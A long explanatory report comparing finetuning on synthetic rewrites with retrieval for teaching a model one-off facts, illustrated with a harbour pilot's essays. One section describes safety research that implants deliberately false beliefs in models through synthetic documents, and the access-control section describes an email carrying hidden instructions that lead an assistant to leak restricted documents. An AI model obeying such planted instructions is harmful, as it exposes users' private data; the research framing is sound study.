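| Five paraphrases of it | 56.7% | 67.3% | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five genres | 77.2% | 86.9% | 87.8% | 80.1% |
| One encyclopedia entry | 70.1% | 84.4% | 84.6% | 82.4% |

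Extra copies and paraphrases made almost no difference in retrieval, but in training, rewording alone greatly improved recall in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. If a model can extract the answer from the first copy, the second adds nothing, and if it misreads the first, it will probably misread the second in the same way.

Documents from different genres did help, and Ross and colleagues attribute the improvement to the diversity itself. To rule out matching wording as the explanation, they repeated the test with the 8-billion-weight Llama model on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer in exact or nearly exact words. Accuracy still rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five genres.

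Much of the advantage of the sets of five may also have come from the encyclopedia entry they always included, which states the fact clearly. In the last row of the table, a single encyclopedia entry did almost as well as all five genres, and for Gemma it did slightly better. A single social media post did much worse, averaging 53% across the four models. The comparison is rough because the encyclopedia results come from a different and smaller set of questions.

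Repetition in the prompt can still help by drawing the model's attention to the relevant text. Soudani and colleagues took the sentence from the retrieved passages that best matched the question and repeated it at the top of the prompt. This raised StableLM2's accuracy on one set of questions from 63.5% to 66.0%, but made no clear difference for Llama 3.

Repetition can also do harm when passages disagree. Ross and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which repeating a claim made models more likely to accept it, even when all the copies came from one source. Copies also take up space in the prompt. If the store contains five copies of the pilot's essay about painting the hull, they could fill it and keep out the one passage that mentions the rudder.

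## Can a one-off fact be made learnable by rewriting it many times?

The developer could ask a language model to write a hundred new texts from the essay about the pilot's rudder, such as a letter to a friend, an entry in the yard's records and a list of questions with answers, and train on those instead of the essay. If every text gives the repair date, three passes over them show the model the date 300 times in a hundred wordings, instead of three times in one wording. The new texts add no information about the repair beyond what the essay contains.

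The model that writes the texts, called the generator, may omit the date or get it wrong. How often it does this matters as much as how many texts it writes.

### Ways to rewrite a text

Rephrasing is the simplest method. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) prompted a generator to reword each document, keeping every entity, date and place and adding nothing. The generator's output is partly random, so rerunning the prompt gives another version. For question-answer generation, they prompted it to write every question that can be answered from the document, each with a short answer.

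Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, proposed a method called EntiGraph, which has two steps:

1. The generator lists the entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For every pair and every group of three entities, the generator receives the whole document again and writes about how those entities are related in it.

An essay with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so EntiGraph would produce 1,330 texts from it, one for each prompt. If the entities include both the rudder and the repair date, 19 of the prompts name both.

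Active Reading, the method Lin and colleagues proposed, lets the generator choose how to vary the text. The generator first suggests study strategies that suit the document, then applies each one separately. For a page about an engineering award, the strategies included putting the winners on a timeline and writing a song with their names. In a second version, the prompt describes the test the model will face, such as a trivia competition, and the generator lists questions about everything in the document before suggesting strategies.

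In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the generator's strategies with seven fixed prompts. The generator uses them to write key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. The developer can have it run each prompt any number of times.

The examples below are invented, but they show how differently the methods could treat the pilot's essay.

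| Method | Possible text about the rudder |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "On 14 March 2019 the yard lifted out the boat and mended the rudder." |
| Questions and answers | "When did the yard repair the rudder? 14 March 2019." |
| EntiGraph | A paragraph on what the yard has to do with the rudder |
| Active Reading | A timeline of the boat's repairs |
| SPA | Two readers discuss how the pilot noticed the fault |

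The developer then trains the model on the synthetic texts by continued pretraining, usually with some ordinary web text mixed in to limit forgetting.

### How much the model learns

Yang, Band and colleagues tested EntiGraph on QuALITY, a set of 265 articles and short books with 4,609 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 Turbo expanded the 1.3 million source tokens into 455 million. Training Llama 3 8B on these raised its closed-book accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, and accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the synthetic text. Training on the original texts alone lowered accuracy slightly. Rephrasing the texts helped less than EntiGraph, although the researchers stopped generating rephrased text at 38 million tokens. GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without access to the texts, so its prior knowledge of them probably does not explain the whole gain.

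Lin and colleagues used shorter, more factual questions. Some came from SimpleQA, a collection of questions about obscure facts, chosen because language models tend to get them wrong. They took the 3,449 SimpleQA questions with a Wikipedia source and trained Llama 3.1 8B on texts generated from the source articles. They did the same with company filings from the FinanceBench benchmark. The second column below covers the FinanceBench questions that mainly ask for information stated in a filing.

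| Training text | SimpleQA, Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench, stated information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, adapted to the test | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

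Active Reading raised accuracy on the Wikipedia questions from 16% to 66%, as much as putting the right article in the prompt did. Training matched prompting partly because the untrained 8-billion-parameter model was poor at answering from an article. A larger, instruction-tuned Llama model scored 90.6% with the articles in its prompt. On the company filings, putting the document in the prompt still scored 18 points higher than the best training method.

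To get this improvement, each method also produced about 4 billion words of text, more than a million for every test question. The model had probably seen these Wikipedia articles in pretraining, so some of the training may have made stored facts easier to recall instead of teaching new ones. That would not help with the pilot's repair date, which the model did not see in pretraining.

Tang and colleagues came closer to testing small details in *SPA*, which used 200 short Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a reading test in which each answer is a phrase from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B answered 31.3% of the 974 questions correctly before any of this training and 91.3% after training on up to 3,200 synthetic texts per passage. The latter was almost exactly its score with the passages in its prompt.

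Far fewer texts produce much of that improvement. Accuracy was 58.2% with five texts per passage, the number used in an earlier method called SEAL, and 70.7% with 27. The comparison with 3,200 texts is rough because the methods differ, but 27 texts seem to produce about two-thirds of the total gain.

SEAL uses reinforcement learning to reward a generator for texts that improve test scores. This worked well for small amounts of text, but the generator's outputs became very similar, so accuracy reached only 74.2% at 120 million tokens. Simple rephrasing reached 86.9% with the same number of tokens.

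The ranking of the methods varies between tests. Active Reading beat training on questions and answers on SQuAD and on both of Lin and colleagues' tests, but scored slightly lower on QuALITY when Tang and colleagues used the same generator for both methods. Some of the strategies the generator suggested for QuALITY produced training text that made the model worse than before.

### Training that passes retrieval

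The EntiGraph model still scored below the 60.4% reached by a retrieval system using the original Llama model. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues tested whether more synthetic text would close the gap. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on up to 700 million tokens from each of four methods: rephrasing, EntiGraph, Active Reading, and questions with answers. The gains from all four levelled off, leaving accuracy 4.6% below retrieval in relative terms. Generating the text with a model of 70 billion weights instead of 8 billion improved the documents but made almost no difference to the questions.

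Combining two of the methods worked better. When half the synthetic text was Active Reading documents and half was questions with explained answers, accuracy kept rising up to 700 million tokens and passed retrieval. Han and colleagues improved the documents further with Focal Rewriting, which adds a question to each rewriting prompt and tells the generator to focus on it. The generator then covered more of the source instead of returning to the same topics.

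The researchers tested the full recipe with two 8-billion-weight models on QuALITY, on medical records from LongHealth and on FinanceBench.

| Test | Model | Retrieval alone | Training alone | Training and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
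| FinanceBench | Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training alone beat retrieval alone in five of the six settings, with an average relative gain of 2.6% across all six. Trained models that also used retrieval scored 9.1% higher than retrieval alone, a gain of 5.9 percentage points.

Some of the differences are very small. Llama's lead on LongHealth is about five of the 400 questions. On FinanceBench, which had only 150 questions, Llama's lead is about seven questions and Qwen's deficit is about five.

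Han and colleagues think the mixture works because documents mainly supply facts, while questions also give the model practice in recalling them. To test this, they combined documents about the QuALITY stories with questions about the unrelated medical records. The model did better on QuALITY than after training on the story documents alone, which is consistent with the earlier experiments on practice with other facts. Questions about the stories themselves helped even more.

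The comparison with retrieval is somewhat unequal because the retrieval system's model did not have this practice answering questions. The trained models may be better at answering questions in general, as well as having learned more from the sources. Training the retrieval system's model on questions about unrelated documents would have shown how much of the system's deficit came from lack of practice.

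### The cost of synthetic tokens

Han and colleagues estimate the computation needed as

C ≈ 2MD + 6ND

where M is the number of weights in the generator, N is the number in the model being trained, and D is the number of synthetic tokens. Writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per generator weight, and training on it takes about six per weight of the trained model. Their largest run used a 70-billion-weight generator to write 700 million tokens for an 8-billion-weight model:

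2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10⁸) + 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations

At the peak speed they assume for one Nvidia H100 processor, this would take 18.5 hours.

They also estimated how much synthetic text Qwen3 models of different sizes would need to match retrieval on QuALITY. Their version of the source texts has about 1.6 million tokens. The last two columns below are calculated from that figure and the formula, assuming the same generator and processor speed.

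| Weights in the trained model | Synthetic tokens per source token | Total synthetic tokens | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 102 | 163 million | 5 hours |
| 8 billion | 142 | 227 million | 6 hours |
| 4 billion | 177 | 283 million | 6.5 hours |
| 1.7 billion | 813 | 1.3 billion | 27 hours |

The smallest model requires the most computation overall. Training it takes little, but it needs eight times as much generated text as the largest model, and generating that text accounts for 93% of the computation.

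All four multiples are extrapolated from fitted curves. Han and colleagues trained these models on at most 88 million synthetic tokens and extended the curves until they reached retrieval's accuracy. The curves reached it at slightly less than twice as much text for the 14-billion-weight model and about 15 times as much, or 1.3 billion tokens, for the smallest. The Llama model improved steadily up to 700 million tokens, which makes the other three estimates plausible, but 1.3 billion is beyond that range.

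Real processing times would also be several times longer, because processors rarely run at peak speed and the formula leaves out the work of reading the source for each new text. The formula counts only one training pass, but Han and colleagues made two. A developer who pays for a commercial generator may care more about its price. Tang and colleagues slightly exceeded EntiGraph's accuracy on QuALITY using a generator that cost about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

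Computation should not be a serious obstacle for the pilot's essays. If each of the 200 essays has 60 sentences of 20 tokens, the collection has 240,000 tokens. At 142 synthetic tokens per original token, the generator would write 34 million tokens, and the whole process would take slightly less than an hour at peak speed. It is unknown whether the same multiple applies to such a small collection.

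### Whether the repair date survives

If the generator covered every sentence equally, those 34 million tokens would include about 142 versions of the sentence about the repair. But the generator is much more likely to write at length about the essay's main subject and mention the date only occasionally.

The prompts can lead a generator to leave out such details. The version of the EntiGraph prompt that Han and colleagues used asks for as many entities as possible, including people, places, objects and concepts, but does not mention dates. If the generator leaves the repair date off the list, none of the later prompts will focus on it. The rephrasing and question prompts written by Lin and colleagues are less likely to miss the date because both ask explicitly for dates.

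Lin and colleagues also measured coverage by having a language model judge, for 100 of the SimpleQA questions, whether each synthetic text contained the answer. With every method, most of the answers appeared in at least one of the first 75 texts written from the source document. This is encouraging because the questions were about obscure details. However, it is a low standard for training, because a fact that appears in only one of 75 texts is still close to being a one-off fact.

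Covering the answers isn't enough either. The model learned more from Active Reading than from the generated questions, even though the questions covered the most answers. Lin and colleagues attribute this to Active Reading's greater variety, since its texts from the same source shared fewer phrases.

*SPA* may have done so well on SQuAD partly because the passages are short. Each has about 150 tokens, so a generator has few details to choose from and thousands of texts in which to mention them. One of the pilot's essays would be eight times as long. Splitting the essays into short passages before rewriting them might therefore help the model learn the repair date, as long as each passage still makes clear whose boat it is about. Han and colleagues found that leaving out identifying information, such as a story's title and author, lowered accuracy.

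QuALITY, the main test on which training beat retrieval, is much less informative about passing details. Its stories average about 5,000 tokens, and many of its questions, such as what an author thinks about something, require understanding the story. In Yang, Band and colleagues' retrieval system, the search found text from the right story for 99.6% of the questions, but the model answered only 60.4% correctly, so the difficulty was mostly in understanding the story or fitting enough of it into the prompt. A question about the repair date requires only one sentence, which a model can copy. FinanceBench's questions about stated information are closer to the repair-date question, and on those, putting the document in the prompt clearly beat Active Reading.

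Yang, Band and colleagues' theory of EntiGraph doesn't address the problem of one-off facts, because it assumes that a model learns a directly stated fact, such as the rudder's repair date, from a single statement. The theory simplifies a document to a set of direct links between entities, and assumes that training stores every link perfectly. If the document links A to B and B to C, EntiGraph can write a text that links A to C, and training then stores that link too. Accuracy rises until the model has every link that follows from the source. This explains how rewriting can teach conclusions that the source never states.

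The generator can also introduce errors. Yang, Band and colleagues read a few of the books and checked some of the texts that GPT-4 Turbo had written about them. They found no false statements, but expected errors to be more common with difficult material such as research papers. Tang and colleagues told their generator to keep strictly to the source. Neither step measures the error rate for minor details. Some of the *SPA* prompts may be riskier than others, because asking for a case study or a list of implications encourages the generator to go beyond the text. If the generator mixes up the dates when the yard painted the hull and repaired the rudder, and repeats the mistake in many texts, training will teach the wrong date as effectively as it would the right one.

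A model trained on accurate texts can still confuse similar facts. When Lin and colleagues added many other Wikipedia articles to the training data, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. One model, asked who won an award in 2010, named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. It had learned who had won the award but not in which years. A much higher learning rate and more ordinary web text restored the lost accuracy, though the researchers could not explain why the web text helped. When they applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia, using a trillion synthetic tokens, the model scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, three times its original score but far below the 66% from training on only the relevant articles.

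A developer who knows which details matter can avoid much of this dilution. Focal Rewriting does this by telling the generator to focus on a question such as "When did the yard repair the rudder?" O'Neill and colleagues needed 24 varied examples to teach their model a fact it could use, so a thousand chosen facts might need about 24,000 short texts. But somebody has to choose the facts before users ask about them. The alternative is to let the generator list every question an essay can answer, which spreads the training over many details that nobody will ask about.

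### Synthetic documents about a chosen fact

Safety researchers already use synthetic documents to teach models single chosen facts, many of them deliberately false. If developers could control what a model takes to be true, they might be able to make it safer. That would require the model to act on an implanted fact as well as repeat it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 facts, including the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F. They prepared the training data for each fact in several steps:

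1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true.
2. A generator proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and then ideas for documents of each type.
3. It wrote the documents, criticised them and revised them.
4. The researchers put a short marker before each document and mixed the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

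They then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each fact. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to mention the fact in unrelated replies.

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining, and they measure it in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact when told to reason from first principles or when another model argues against it. The third measure compares the model's internal representations of implanted facts with those of true statements.

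Finetuning on synthetic documents did well on all three measures, except with facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Prompts written to be as convincing as possible also led models to use the false facts, but the models often abandoned those facts under pressure. Directly editing selected weights worked poorly throughout.

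The internal measure gave a less clear result. Classifiers trained on ordinary true and false statements usually labelled the implanted falsehoods as true. A stricter classifier, trained partly on other implanted facts, still identified most of them as false. It failed only on the most plausible ones, which concerned events shortly before or after the end of the model's training data.

The repair date should be one of the easier facts to implant, because it contradicts nothing the model has already learned. For the same reason, prompts may work better for this date than they did in these tests. The claim that cakes bake at 450°F conflicts with thousands of recipes in the model's training data, but the model has no other source for the date of the pilot's repair. However, these tests mostly measured which of two versions an answer fitted better, which is easier than recalling an exact date.

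At 500 tokens each, 40,000 documents for one fact would contain 20 million tokens, over half of what the earlier estimate allowed for all 200 essays. Fewer documents may be enough. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 per fact for its ordinary finetuned models. It also tests a combination of training and prompting that needs fewer documents per fact. For each of many facts, the model trains on 200 to 500 documents with the fact stated in a marked part of the prompt, so that it learns to treat whatever appears there as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the facts held up less well when a user kept disagreeing.

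Before generating thousands of texts about the pilot, the developer should read the first five or so, compare them with the essays and correct the prompt. Generators tend to reuse the same few names, so an invented colleague could appear in hundreds of her supposed memories. The prompt can forbid names that are not in the essays, and a second model can check every text for the correct date.

The finetuned chatbot also needs testing in conversation. It may give the repair date when asked directly but fail to use it when a user asks whether the pilot could have been out fishing that day. Training texts that resemble such conversations can help. Leaving out the web pages can also make the model use its new facts more readily, but the pilot may then bring up her rudder when someone asks about the weather. Training a chat model on plain documents can stop it from ending replies where it should,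 so that it continues into unrelated text. Testing versions saved at different points in training would show when such problems begin.

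## Which facts should go into the weights and which into a document store?

The developer doesn't need one method for everything in the pilot's essays. Some facts can go into the weights and others into a document store. A few short ones can go into a fixed prompt, which is text the developer places before every conversation. Eight questions about a fact help to decide where it belongs:

| Question about the fact | Favours the weights | Favours the store |
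|---|---|---|
| How many differently worded documents state it? | Many | One or two |
| Does the exact wording or number matter? | No | Yes |
| How often does it change? | Rarely | Often |
| Must the chatbot cite a source for it? | No | Yes |
| Might someone need it deleted? | No | Yes |
| Must some users not see it? | No | Yes |
| Will questions name it clearly enough for a search? | No | Yes |
| Should it shape answers about other things? | Yes | No |

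A fact that must be deletable should stay out of the weights, no matter how many documents state it. The number of documents only indicates whether finetuning is likely to work, since search can find both common and rare facts.

### Exact details

Finetuned models often get details only roughly right, and a roughly right date or email address is no use to a user.

The University of Toronto Faculty of Dentistry's *Six Failed Runs* describes attempts to finetune a model on 94 policy documents. After training on 164 question-answer pairs, with about 15 exposures per fact, the model made up email addresses and form names. A later model, trained on 2,198 pairs, passed all ten practice questions but still referred real users to documents that don't exist. The account is informal, its tests are tiny, and it was written to explain why the faculty chose retrieval, but the errors are the kind we would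 expect given the controlled experiments.

### Facts that change

The owner of a document store updates it by replacing a document, and the next answer can use the new version. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) made updates more precise by training a model to query a database of single facts mid-sentence, so editing one entry changes what the model writes from then on.

The pilot's essays are her own words, so the developer may not want to edit them. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (2026) suggests adding each correction as a separate document of one to three sentences, worded so that searches will find it. The owner can delete the correction without changing the original.

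A store of changing facts also needs dates. Liu, Cao and Li (2026) found this in *RAG or Learning* when they tested several ways of updating Llama 3.1 8B with events from January 2024 to October 2025. Each recent question in the table required one dated fact, several facts about one subject, or facts about several subjects.

| | Before 2024 | One fact | One subject | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
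| Original model | 46.0% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| LoRA finetuning | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% | 17.0% |
| Retrieval with a timeline | 50.5% | 92.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% |

Plain retrieval did badly on older facts because the store held only recent ones. When asked who the world's richest person was in March 2014, the system could retrieve only people who held the title ten years later.

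The timeline method retrieves facts from the right period, sorts them by date and prompts the model to add what it remembers from before. When Liu and colleagues left out the prompt to remember, GPT-4o's accuracy on older facts fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. The pilot's essays should therefore be stored with their dates, so that the chatbot can tell the depth she measured over a sandbar in 2015 from the depth in 2024.

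Training can sometimes update facts stored in the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested several training methods on 500 changed Wikipedia facts. Methods designed to keep the model stable failed to learn the changes, while a reinforcement learning method learned them and preserved the model's other performance. However, its reward came from questions about the changed facts, so somebody had to identify those facts first. Each update would also need another training run.

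### Citation, deletion and access

A retrieval system can show users the passage it put in the prompt, but the model may have ignored that passage when it answered. KARLA gives stronger evidence of the source by inserting database entries directly into the text and marking them. On test passages about general knowledge, 22% of the tokens came from the database, and readers could trace only those tokens to an entry. Finetuning leaves no link between an answer and a particular document.

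Facts are also much easier to delete from a document store. Methods for removing a fact from a model's weights, known as unlearning, often don't remove it completely. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model may still infer a deleted fact from related ones. If the chatbot forgets the repair date but remembers that the boat missed a race that week, it could still work out roughly when the repair happened. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how later finetuning on harmless data can also bring back deleted content, and *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that even unrelated data can do this.

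Deleting a document from the store does not remove every trace of it if the model has also trained on it. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) tested image classifiers with an editable memory and found that they still showed signs of having trained on entries after those entries were deleted. Language models may differ in the details, but they also keep traces of documents they have trained on.

The same problem arises when some users must not see a fact. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue that a company should give a finetuned model only to users who may read every document in its finetuning data. If the pilot's employer restricts one of her 200 essays, only people allowed to read that essay should use a chatbot trained on all of them. The developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but this becomes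 expensive as the number of groups grows.

A retrieval system can check permissions for each question. *Permit* (2026) describes two common methods, filtering the retrieved documents and removing sensitive details from the answer. The check must cover everyone who will see the output. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, Alice uses an assistant to answer an email from Bob. Bob could hide instructions in his email that make the assistant retrieve documents only Alice may read and include their contents in the reply.

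### Facts nobody would search for

Retrieval works best when the question resembles the passage. For example, a search can easily find the passage that answers "When did the yard repair your rudder?" But suppose one essay explains that the pilot has distrusted fog ever since a tanker lost its steering in it. This should affect her answer to "Would you bring a ship in tonight?", though a search could miss the essay because the question mentions neither fog nor a tanker.

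Letting the model search repeatedly can help. Liu and colleagues used this method to raise Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy from 23.7% to 47.5% on questions about several subjects. But the model still has to detect that there is something to look for.

Such facts therefore belong in the weights or the fixed prompt. Ordinary finetuning on one essay won't be enough, since even models that can state a fact often fail to use it. The developer would need to rewrite the tanker story in many forms, including conversations where it influences a decision. If there are only a few such facts, adding them to the fixed prompt is much simpler.

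### Training a model to use retrieved passages

Storing facts in a chatbot's weights and also retrieving documents usually works better than doing either alone. But finetuning on questions and answers can make a model worse at using retrieved passages. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) proposed retrieval-augmented finetuning as a remedy.

Each training example contains a question, several passages and an answer with its reasoning. In some examples, one passage contains the answer and the other four are irrelevant. In the rest, all the passages are irrelevant, so the model has to memorize the answer. The reasoning quotes the relevant passage word for word, which trains the model to find the right text before answering.

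The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from Wikipedia, and on two tests of writing software commands from documentation.

| | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with retrieval | 0.03% | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Finetuned on questions, no passages | 6.4% | 61.1% | 86.6% |
| The same finetuned model with retrieval | 4.4% | 42.6% | 60.3% |
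| Retrieval-augmented finetuning | 35.3% | 74.0% | 86.9% |

The model finetuned only on questions did worse on all three tests when it was given passages. Retrieval-augmented finetuning avoided this, although it barely improved on closed-book answers for TensorFlow Hub. The original model scored so low on HotpotQA partly because its answers were in the wrong style, so the table overstates how much training improved its reading.

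The most effective share of training examples containing the right passage ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the test. The faculty of dentistry also trained a model this way. The model answered all six practice questions correctly with retrieval, but without retrieval it did worse than a model with no finetuning.

### When a document always or never comes with its passage

In the original method, each question either comes with the right passage or does not. *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can therefore learn different behaviors for different documents.

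One study finetuned Mistral 7B on questions about a five-chapter IBM manual. The training data never included the right passage with questions about chapters 1 to 3, and always included it with questions about chapters 4 and 5. A second model was trained on a random mixture, so the same question could appear both with and without its passage. The table shows the share of words in the reference answers that also appeared in the models' answers.

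| Chapters | Search during testing | Fixed assignment | Random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3, never with passage | succeeded | 76.0% | 79.9% |
| 1–3, never with passage | failed | 71.3% | 70.9% |
| 4–5, always with passage | succeeded | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| 4–5, always with passage | failed | 68.1% | 75.0% |

The model with the fixed assignment had relied on passages for chapters 4 and 5 during training, and it did poorly on those chapters when the search failed. It also made less use of correct passages for chapters 1 to 3. A developer who trains the pilot's chatbot this way should therefore train it on each essay's questions both with and without the essay.

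The full method, PA-RAG, also trains on several wordings of each answer. It raised the share of answers that a Llama model judged correct from 56.4% to 89.8% when the search failed, but only from 94.1% to 96.1% when the search succeeded. These figures may overstate the method's benefit. The researchers generated many questions from the same text and split them at random into training and test sets, so some test questions probably had close equivalents in the training data.

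### Adding facts to a chat model afterwards

PA-RAG needs synthetic questions that cover the whole source. Continued pretraining on the documents would cover everything, but it can damage a chat model's ability to follow instructions. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, avoided this by training the facts into the base model and then transferring the change to the chat model:

W_new = W_chat + α ΔW

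ΔW is the LoRA correction that the base model learns from the documents and a small number of questions. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, by testing several values. During training, the base model uses the chat model's token vectors so that the correction fits the chat model better.

The next table compares versions of Mistral 7B that all used retrieval. Its columns cover the same IBM manual and ten articles from QuALITY.

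| | Manual, search failed | Manual, all questions | QuALITY, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 54.2% | 71.8% | 50.4% |
| Retrieval-augmented finetuning | 68.9% | 79.9% | 43.2% |
| PA-RAG | 74.1% | 84.7% | 38.8% |
| DKL | 79.3% | 86.6% | 54.6% |

Training on the manual took about 7 minutes with DKL, compared with 43 with PA-RAG. DKL's synthetic questions and answers contained half as many words as the source, while PA-RAG's contained about ten times as many.

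On QuALITY, the two methods that relied entirely on synthetic questions did worse than no finetuning. Bhushan and colleagues attribute this to the questions' uneven coverage. For example, the generator wrote several questions about the short-term risks in one article but only one about the long-term risk. When asked about long-term risks, the trained models often described short-term ones, even when the prompt included the right passage. A model could likewise get the pilot's repair date wrong if the generator wrote many questions about the boat's other repairs.

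DKL's lead over PA-RAG across all questions about the manual is within the margin of error, and PA-RAG scored higher with Llama 3.1 8B (82.8% versus 80.2%). DKL also requires the base version of the model, which developers don't always release.

### A persona tool that retrieves memories

A separate tool by the pseudonymous developer lumpenspace, also called *RAFT* (version 3.1, September 2026), applies the combination to imitating a particular person. It takes the person's conversations and other writings as input.

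For each exchange, the tool searches the person's writings for relevant memories, summarises them and places the summaries between the question and the person's real reply. Finetuning on these examples is meant to teach the model how the person draws on past writing in conversation. When a user later asks the chatbot a question, the tool retrieves memories in the same way.

The search considers only texts dated before the conversation. Otherwise, a training example could include an essay in which the person later described that exchange, and the model could learn to copy the reply from the essay instead of producing it from earlier memories. A search always returns something, and a small model asked to summarise an irrelevant essay may invent an opinion for its author, so the tool also drops any recollection that doesn't quote a sentence word for word from its source. This check confirms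 that the source contains the sentence, but the summary may still misinterpret it.

These are sensible precautions, but the documentation doesn't show that the design works. It mentions a framework for comparing generated replies with real ones but reports no scores. The developer would need the pilot's interviews or messages as well as her essays, because the tool requires real conversations as training examples and doesn't turn essays into invented dialogue.

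### When the weights and the passage disagree

When a system combines finetuning with retrieval, the weights and the retrieved passage may contain different answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested what five models do with false statements about 450 subjects from PopQA, such as the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. In the middle columns, the model had answered from memory before it saw the statement.

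| | Statement, then question | After answering, obscure subject | After answering, popular subject | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

The models usually followed the statement when it came directly before the question. They followed it less often when they had already committed to an answer, especially about popular subjects. Instructions made the largest difference for most models. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time.

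The models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a statement, so many of the statements contradicted a guess rather than a fact the model had learned. But Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini also followed nearly all the statements about popular subjects when they hadn't already given an answer.

In *TokenMem* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), smaller open models followed passages less reliably. With plain retrieval, models of 4 to 14 billion weights followed false passages on 19–33% of elementary science questions and 45–61% of medical ones. The researchers had compressed each passage to 64 tokens, which may have removed useful text. The models also reasoned before answering and could sometimes work out the correct science themselves, which they could not do for an arbitrary fact such as a repair date.

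Whether a model follows a supplied text or its own memory also depends on model size and wording. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, tested 31 open models with false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but this varied greatly between model families. Rewording the question alone shifted one model's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. Replacing the single sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the text more, so developers should probably store facts in full passages rather than as isolated statements.

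The repair date should cause few conflicts because finetuning barely stores it. The pilot's profession is more likely to cause them. If she retires, a note in the store will correct the chatbot when a user asks about her job, but the search may not find the note when a user asks how her day was. The developer should put her retirement in the fixed prompt as well.

If the chatbot is told to trust the retrieved passages, a failed search does more harm, so the instruction should also allow the chatbot to say that the passages don't contain the answer.

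### Sorting the pilot's facts

| Fact | Essays | What decides | Where it should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen is in Scotland | several | The model already knows it | Neither |
| Her short sentences and dry jokes | 200 | They shape every answer | Weights |
| She is a harbour pilot | 60 | Many varied statements, and it shapes many answers | Weights and fixed prompt |
| She distrusts fog because of the tanker | 1 | It should shape answers nobody would search for | Fixed prompt, or weights after rewriting |
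| The yard repaired the rudder on 14 March 2019 | 1 | Exact date, easy to search for | Store |
| The depth over a sandbar | 1 | Exact number that changes | Store, with its date |
| A colleague's illness | 1 | It may need deleting, and some users shouldn't see it | Restricted part of the store |

The developer should also cut the passage about the colleague's illness from the essays before finetuning. The other essays can go into both the finetuning data and the document store, since finetuning on them teaches style and the store supplies the details.

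Training the facts into the weights could still be cheaper if the chatbot answers enough questions, because retrieval makes every prompt longer. In the PA-RAG experiments, Bhushan and colleagues retrieved five 512-token passages per question, adding 2,560 tokens to each prompt. The pilot's essays contain about 240,000 tokens. The table shows how many questions the chatbot must answer before retrieval costs more than training.

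| Training | Training tokens | Questions, counting tokens | Questions, counting computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes over the essays | 720,000 | about 280 | about 840 |
| 142 synthetic tokens per original token | 34 million | about 13,000 | about 156,000 |

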